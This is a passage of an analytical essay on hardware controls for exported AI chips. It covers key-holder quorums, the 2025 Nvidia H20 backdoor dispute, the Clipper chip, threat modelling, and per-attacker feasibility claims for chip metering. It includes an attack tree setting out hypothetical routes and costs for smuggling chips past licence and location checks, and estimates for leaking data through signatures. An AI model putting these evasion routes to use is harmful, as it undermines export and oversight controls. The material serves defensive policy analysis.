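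| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a theft | Yearly chance of permanent loss | Time without service per year | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 1% | 1% | About 4 days | 1 million |
| One key, five holders with full copies | 4.9% | Almost zero | Almost none | 1 million |
| 100 keys for batches of 10,000, each with its own holder | 63% for at least one key | 63% for at least one key | About 4 days for each batch | 10,000 per key |
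| One key, any three of five holders must sign | 0.001% | 0.001% | About 5 minutes | 1 million |
| One key, all five holders must sign | Almost zero | 4.9% | About 18 days | 1 million |

Giving each batch of chips its own key makes it much less likely that every chip is exposed to theft at once, but much more likely that some are. The expected number exposed each year is 10,000 with either one key or a hundred. Separate keys are therefore a poor defence against a project that needs only 10,000 chips, because it can succeed by stealing any one of the hundred keys.

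Mixing the batches before sale would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends giving each customer a random collection of devices, so that nobody can buy a whole batch that someone sabotaged in the factory. The same precaution would work for keys. A project with 10,000 mixed chips could unlock only about 100 of them with one stolen key. If someone destroyed a key, an owner of 100,000 mixed chips would lose about 1,000, whereas an owner whose 10,000 chips all came from that key's batch would lose all of them.

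A three-of-five quorum lowers the risks of both theft and loss but adds some delay. If the five holders take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 48 hours to respond to a request, a three-of-five quorum would take 4 hours, and a rule that all five must sign would take 48. Neither delay matters much for a routine renewal with weeks to spare, but after a power cut the chips would be idle until enough holders had signed.

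The low figures for the quorum assume that the holders are independent. With 10,000 circuits per chip and daily licences, a million chips would need 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second. No official could check each one, so every holder would need automatic signing software. If all five used the same software, and it had a 0.1% chance per year of a flaw that exposed every share, the risk of theft would be about 100 times the figure in the table. Bank managers made a similar mistake when they gave both halves of a master key to one engineer.

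A quorum also does little to protect a minority. If five governments held the shares and three had to sign, any three could license their own chips and refuse everyone else's. Requiring all five to sign would let any one of them stop every chip. An irrevocable list of permitted work, which Petrie and colleagues have discussed, would at least keep approved models running during such a dispute.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

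In 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling chips that already had such controls. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had just reversed a restriction on selling it there.

China's cyberspace regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology, according to TRT World. It also mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

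The announcement didn't name the experts. According to a reader's comment under a blog post by Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the China analyst Paul Triolo said he was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail. American researchers had already argued publicly that location checks and licences could be built using security features already in Nvidia's chips. The regulator may have taken claims that such controls were feasible as evidence that they existed.

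Nvidia denied the allegation the same week, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that chips should never have such features. It called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and said they create single points of failure.

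A Chinese buyer could check only part of this denial. If H20s ran for months on an isolated network, they almost certainly had no expiring licence, because chips that need renewals would have stopped. But this test would not detect a hidden circuit triggered by a particular signal. The buyer could block such a signal by isolating the chips permanently, though they would then be much less useful for serving customers.

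Nvidia's argument about single points of failure is convincing when one key controls a million chips, but less convincing when a quorum of key holders must agree. Its examples also cover more kinds of machine than most proposals do. Nvidia lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its processors, whereas the Chip Security Act concerns high-end data-centre chips. A licence failure could still affect a hospital that ran its AI models on those chips.

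### Whether an owner-run check is a backdoor

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that a ping-based location check is not a backdoor, which it defines as hidden, undocumented access. Under its proposal, the owner would run the location software openly, using secure channels that already exist for managing chips. The software couldn't read the chip's work or slow it down, and the company would notify the government only if it found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

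The page quotes Nvidia's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits Nvidia's first word, "optional". The omission matters because owners can avoid any risk a voluntary check creates by refusing it, but they lose that choice if the law requires the check.

Nvidia itself has since made Fleet Intelligence mandatory for overseas cloud companies. In December 2025, it described the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that could read data from GPUs but not change how they worked. The software remained largely opt-in until the new requirement, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

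Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia couldn't use the tool to turn off smuggled GPUs even if it found them. But Nvidia says that, besides location, the tool sends data on power use, temperature, errors, utilisation and networking to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model, so an intruder in Nvidia's service might learn when a developer had started a large run and roughly how big it was. Nvidia is publishing the code of the software that customers install, which lets them check what data leaves their servers, though it's harder for them to check who reads it afterwards.

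### The Clipper chip and telephone taps

Both sides of the chip debate cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. Each call carried a block of data from which the government could recover the key for that call, and the receiving chip would not work if the block's 16-bit checksum was wrong.

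In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false blocks until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The user could then send strongly encrypted communications that the government couldn't read. Splitting the keys between two agencies didn't prevent this, because the attack didn't require either half.

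Nvidia says researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip that malicious parties could have used to tamper with it. The flaw Blaze found is poor evidence of a risk from outsiders, because it let the owner bypass the control and didn't help an outsider listen in. It is a better warning about licences and location checks, where one small mistake could let every owner bypass the mechanism.

Clipper is also a precedent for losing customers' trust. CSIS says that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives on privacy grounds while American companies lost business, and it expects chip tracking to have a similar effect. The Center for AI Safety objects that a location check needs no new hardware and, unlike Clipper, can't read anyone's messages. That distinction is fair for location checks, but it wouldn't apply to a mechanism that inspected the code or data on a chip, which would give someone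 other than the owner access to private information, as Clipper did.

Telephone taps are a better precedent for the danger from outsiders. A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered taps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

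The tapping systems were legal, publicly known and run by the companies themselves, so they weren't backdoors by the Center for AI Safety's definition. The hackers apparently got into them anyway. But the hackers also took data from other parts of the networks, so the companies would have had a serious breach even without those systems. The tapping systems were also worth attacking because they gave access to private communications and showed whom the police were watching, whereas a location service would hold far less information.

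### Comparing features by the harm they allow

| Feature | What an outsider could learn | What an outsider could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Location reply | The chip's rough location | Nothing, unless a licence depends on it |
| Fleet monitoring | Location, power use, workload and faults | Nothing, if the software can only read |
| Fail-closed licence | Little, unless renewal requests hide data | Every chip under the key |
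| Workload monitoring | Code, data or model weights | Nothing, unless it can also block work |

The more data a governance feature sends out, the more an altered chip could leak through it. A typical digital signature is 64 bytes long. If 100,000 chips each answered one ping a week and a hidden circuit replaced every signature with stolen data, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 6,000 years, though a password would fit in a single reply. Licence renewals are riskier because they send more data. If the same cluster sent out its 16 gigabytes of one-time numbers every day, the whole model could leak in 125 days. This attack requires someone to have altered the chips, which a customer who doesn't trust the manufacturer or its government might reasonably fear.

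### A second threat model

Regulators who assess feasibility only against the owner can therefore choose the wrong mechanism. A fail-closed licence is stronger than a location check against a company hiding its chips, because it stops the chips instead of only reporting them. But the licence is also much more dangerous if an outsider wants to cause an outage. Regulators need to state who the outsiders are, what access and money they have, and how many lawful chips they would have to stop or spy on for the mechanism to have failed. The answers may differ between a cluster that trains models and one that runs a hospital's models.

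Lawmakers have partly recognised this risk. According to CSIS, the original Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to ensure that the mechanisms it mandated didn't introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. Nobody could meet that standard if it were read literally, since any new software may have an exploitable flaw. To apply it sensibly, the department would have to specify which attacker the mechanisms must withstand, for example a criminal group that has broken into the owner's network but holds no signing keys.

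Protecting a chip against both its owner and outsiders is hard because the owner is also best placed to check it for backdoors. Signed firmware stops a company from deleting a licence check, but it also stops an honest company from installing firmware it has inspected and built itself. If a chip destroys its keys when someone opens it, an owner who looks inside for a hidden circuit loses a $30,000 chip.

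The one-time numbers in the off-switch design involve the same conflict. If they are random, an owner can't tell whether they contain stolen data. Petrie's alternative, in which each circuit counts its licences, would let the owner predict every number and confirm that nothing else was leaving. But the circuit must record each licence in permanent memory, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the voltage source needed to write to it. An owner who did this could reuse old licences, so the counting design may be easier to cheat than the random one.

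Some of this conflict is avoidable. A location reply needs a signature to prevent forgery, but it doesn't need to be secret, so the regulator could let the owner read it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using open designs, with a written justification for every choice, and giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack. Owners could then rely on other people's inspections without opening their own chips. These inspections are more reliable for software and circuit designs than for physical defences, which are harder to check.

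For rival blocs of countries, the same work proposes putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs don't match. This would prevent either bloc from secretly using a backdoor in its own processor to approve forbidden work. But each bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

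## Writing the attacker into a feasibility claim

Security engineers use threat modelling to decide which attackers a design must withstand. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, argued that "security" is meaningless without answers to questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" The same is true of "feasible" when it describes a control that people will try to evade.

According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, experts in the late 1990s typically listed the threats, the people behind them and the assets at risk, then shared their conclusions. Additional steps make those conclusions easier to check.

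### From assets to outside testing

Engineers first list what they want to protect. For an exported AI chip, the list could include the licence check, the location report and the operation count. Each needs its own analysis, because an attack that defeats one may leave the others intact.

They then mark the trust boundaries, the lines beyond which someone else is in control. A cloud customer who trusts the data centre can draw the boundary around the building. A regulator who suspects the owner has to draw it around the chip's package. That leaves out the CPU's memory, which the 2025 attacks targeted.

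The next step is to assume that the attacker knows the design. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Rohlf reasons the same way about AI chips, and expects a state to target the source code and the engineers' computers as well as the firmware, so disguising the code does not guarantee security.

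Engineers also state which attacks they have left out. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a defence against attackers who corrupt an AI model by flipping bits in the hardware, assumes an attacker who knows the model in full. It excludes hidden circuits added at the factory, probing inside the chip, and attackers who have taken over the firmware. These exclusions are reasonable when the chip's owner wants the defence to work. In a claim about export controls, leaving out probing would exclude the state laboratory as an attacker, and readers would need to know that.

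Finally, other people try to break the design. Anderson says in *Tamper Resistance* that manufacturers have given his group samples of their competitors' products to attack. Outsiders often examine parts of a system that its designers did not. IBM had mathematically verified the operating system of its 4758 security processor, but the commands that leaked keys were in a banking program that had inherited most of its flaws from older devices.

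### An attack tree for an exported chip

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and divides it into the steps or alternatives that would achieve it. The cost of reaching the goal is the total cost of the steps if the attacker needs all of them, or the cost of the cheapest alternative if any one is enough. The tree below is for a smuggler who wants to run 10,000 chips with a firmware licence check in a barred country for a year without the regulator noticing. The costs are hypothetical.

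- **Get the chips into the country:** a front company with false papers, $10 million
- **Keep them running**, by any one of these:
  - requesting licences in the front company's name, $1 million
  - using a software flaw in the licence check, $100,000
  - altering every chip in a laboratory, $200 million
- **Pass the location check**, by any one of these:
  - showing replicas at an announced inspection, $2 million
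  - bribing someone who runs the check, $5 million
  - extracting every chip's key in a laboratory, $200 million

The cheapest route costs $12.1 million, and the reward is $200 million if each chip is worth $20,000 to the smuggler. Doubling the cost of the laboratory attacks would not deter the smuggler, who would never use them. Schneier makes the same point about email encryption. People worried about key length, although an attacker could more easily record what the victim typed.

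Repairing the software flaw and replacing announced inspections with signed pings would raise the cost to only $16 million. If the regulator closed every route except the laboratory ones, the tree's estimate would be $410 million. That may be too high, because the tree counts altering the chips and extracting their keys as separate work, and a single laboratory campaign might do both.

The tree also changes with the attacker. A state that already has the chips and doesn't care who notices needs only the second step, which costs $100,000. The prices assume that the attacker hires people for each task. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that time may be a better measure than money for an attacker who already has the skills. An attack tree doesn't apply to a careless owner, who isn't trying to attack anything, so for that case the regulator needs a list of likely mistakes instead.

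### Ratings that leave the attacker out

Ansari, for example, rates the maturity of 20 mechanisms and assesses attackers separately. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or is already in use. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research, one that "requires R&D" has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without a formal survey of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

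Nine of the 20 mechanisms have more than one rating. In most cases, the ratings are for different versions of the mechanism, such as a licence that only requires a report and one that the hardware enforces. The ratings depend on how hard someone will try to defeat the mechanism in only three cases: recognising AI training from power and network signals, remote attestation, and location checks.

The three tiers of attacker come later in the paper and don't change the ratings. Physical inspection, for example, is rated "currently deployable", although smugglers have allegedly prepared replica servers for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald say an inspector facing that attacker would have to check that the machines actually run, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and confirm the identity of the staff. One defendant in the server case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local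 law firm. A rating for each attacker would show the difference between a visit with these checks and one without them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates each combination of defence and attacker, though for models in use rather than chips.

Two studies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which share an author, allow a closer comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* specifies its attacker before giving any verdicts. The attacker is one of the most capable states, with physical access to the chips, spending up to billions of dollars to cheat in secret. A defence should make cheating harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. At 100 times as long, a two-week run would take almost four years.

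*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades mechanisms as high, medium or low in readiness without specifying which attackers each must withstand. This makes its medium grade for "model weight security" hard to interpret, since RAND's security levels show that stopping a crime syndicate and stopping a top intelligence agency are very different tasks.

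The studies also appear to disagree about location checks. The first rates pings "High", while the second rates hardware-enabled location tracking "Low". The mechanisms differ somewhat, because the second category includes sealed hardware that nobody has built. But only the first study makes clear what its rating depends on, by warning that a state might extract the chip's key. The second leaves unclear whether a working prototype would be enough to raise the rating, or whether the prototype would also have to withstand attack by a state.

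A feasibility claim has to include the assumed attacker, because even the first study's labels can mislead without it. The study rates the feasibility of firmware licences as "Medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. But it also says the licences are "very unlikely to be secure against state actors" unless something like security cameras supports them. A policy paper that copied only the label would leave out the attacker that the study carefully specified.

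### A template, applied to chip metering

On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator can tell when a training run has passed a legal threshold. The claim "chip metering is feasible" leaves out who might falsify the count. The table has eight fields for each attacker, based on a threshold of 10^25 operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about five months.

| Field | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
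|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | A true count of operations | A true count of operations | A true count of operations |
| Attacker and budget | A firm that forgets to report; spends nothing on evasion | A firm that would gain $20 million; spends less than that | A national programme; spends up to $1 billion |
| Access | Runs the chips with ordinary tools | Also hires engineers and a laboratory | Also has its own chip laboratories |
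| Covert or overt | Neither | Covert | Covert, while it stays in an agreement |
| Number of chips that matters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| How long the defence must hold | Three years | Three years | Three years, with monthly inspections |
| What counts as failure | A run above the threshold goes uncounted | The regulator misses such a run for a year | The state finishes such a run before inspectors notice |
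| What is excluded | Deliberate tampering | Chips without meters; stolen signing keys | Also changes made in the factory, and leaving the agreement openly |

For the careless owner, the claim becomes "Existing chips could give a regulator accurate counts if their owners install the reporting software and leave it alone." Part of this has good evidence, because H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, and Ansari suggests adapting them where cloud companies cooperate. But it is a judgement that software could correctly combine the counts from thousands of chips and that owners would install it.

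For the company, a defensible claim is that a meter in signed firmware, backed by surprise inspections, would probably deter it from hiding a run until someone finds a reusable way round the meter. The evidence is that H100s accept only signed firmware, and that the attacks of 2025 did not break this protection. How long the meter would last is a judgement. Nvidia's mining limiter lasted about a year before a full unlock, which is only one case but gives little reason to expect the meter to last three years. Stating a duration therefore makes the claim more doubtful than a simple "feasible".

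The claim for the state has to be weaker still: "No existing meter would reliably expose a state that falsified the count on 1,000 chips, but a sealed meter might, if opening it always left a visible mark." Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured the two leading designs or tested them against physical attacks. With 300 inspections a month among a million chips, inspectors would have a 78% chance of picking a falsified one within five months. That figure is arithmetic, but the assumption that they would recognise the tampering is a judgement. If the state could disguise half of its tampering, the chance of detection would fall to 53%.

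The exclusions in a feasibility claim matter as much as the verdicts. A company with enough older chips could train on those and avoid metering entirely. The claim can still be true, but the regulator would need a chip register or some other control to cover the older chips.

### Objections to naming the attacker

Naming an attacker makes it easier to manipulate the verdict. A chip maker that opposed a rule could insist that the attacker is a state laboratory and call the rule infeasible, while one selling a security feature could assume a careless customer and call the feature secure. A template can't prevent this, but it shows readers which attacker was assumed, so they can object that, for example, known smugglers look more like a company than a state. It also helps to assess several attackers, as O'Reilly recommends, and to let someone without a commercial interest choose them. CNAS wanted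 the Commerce Department to do this with the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

A second worry is that lawmakers who see the state column will reject anything that fails it, which could be a serious mistake. A location check that stopped 80% of the 450,000 chips reportedly smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would have kept out 360,000, even if a state laboratory could have defeated it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a control doesn't have to be impossible to evade to be valuable, provided it makes evasion more expensive. But they think checking export documents alone would meaningfully test only evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

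The opposite mistake is to rely on an unfinished control. Ansari warns that laws that assume such mechanisms already exist are unenforceable, and recommends funding the research first. Judging feasibility separately for each attacker helps with both mistakes, because a government can adopt a control against companies while recording that it still needs something else against states.

Publishing a threat model could also help attackers, most obviously through its list of exclusions. If a regulator announces that its meters don't cover older chips, evaders will look for older chips. But a company that owns both older and newer chips would discover the gap anyway, and Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on its ignorance. The regulator can still keep some details secret, as a cryptographer does with the key. For example, it could announce that inspectors will examine 300 chips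 a month without revealing which ones.

The objection is stronger for a specific flaw in chips already sold, because the manufacturer may be unable to repair it. In that case, the regulator could publish which type of attacker the chip no longer withstands and tell only the manufacturer how the attack works.

### Stricter settings only after testing

CNAS proposed introducing chip mechanisms in stages, starting with firmware licences, then tamper-evident chips, then tamper-resistant chips that need fewer inspections. Governments would rely on the mechanisms in more hostile settings only after substantial testing. The Commerce Department could promise chip makers access to export markets if they built in the required features.

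The testing would include red-teaming, in which people try to break a system as a real attacker would. CNAS wanted the US cybersecurity agency CISA to run red teams and pay outsiders who report flaws, and suggested starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of current AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests red-teaming by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a public contest. A chip maker shouldn't choose its own testers if passing would open export markets to it.

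A red team's failure is evidence only about attackers with similar resources and access. If a $100,000 prize for breaking a chip goes unclaimed, the chip may be safe from small groups of enthusiasts, but this shows little about whether a laboratory with $50 million could break it. Repeated failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If ten equally good teams tried independently and all failed, another such team could still have up to a 26% chance of success, at 95% confidence. Whoever reports the result should therefore record the team's budget, access and time, using the same fields as the claim being tested.

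Test results can also go out of date. Anderson found that a security device could pass a test for leftover data with one make of memory chip, then fail with chips of the same make bought a year later. The manufacturer had no reason to keep the chips' data retention constant.

A mechanism can get through its first stage with no known attacks and still not be ready for the next. An attacker who finds a flaw while the chips are going only to friendly countries may keep it secret until the government relies on the mechanism somewhere more valuable. Smugglers could also take a few chips from a low-risk country to a state laboratory, which could look for an attack that works on every copy. It would therefore make sense to test for reusable flaws that a state could find before the first large export, even if the mechanism has to withstand only companies in the first stage.

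An amendment by Representative Huizenga of Michigan, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would have the Commerce Department begin with a study to identify mechanisms that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. The word "accessed" could cover customers who rent chips without moving them, in which case the department would have to assess at least two kinds of evader.
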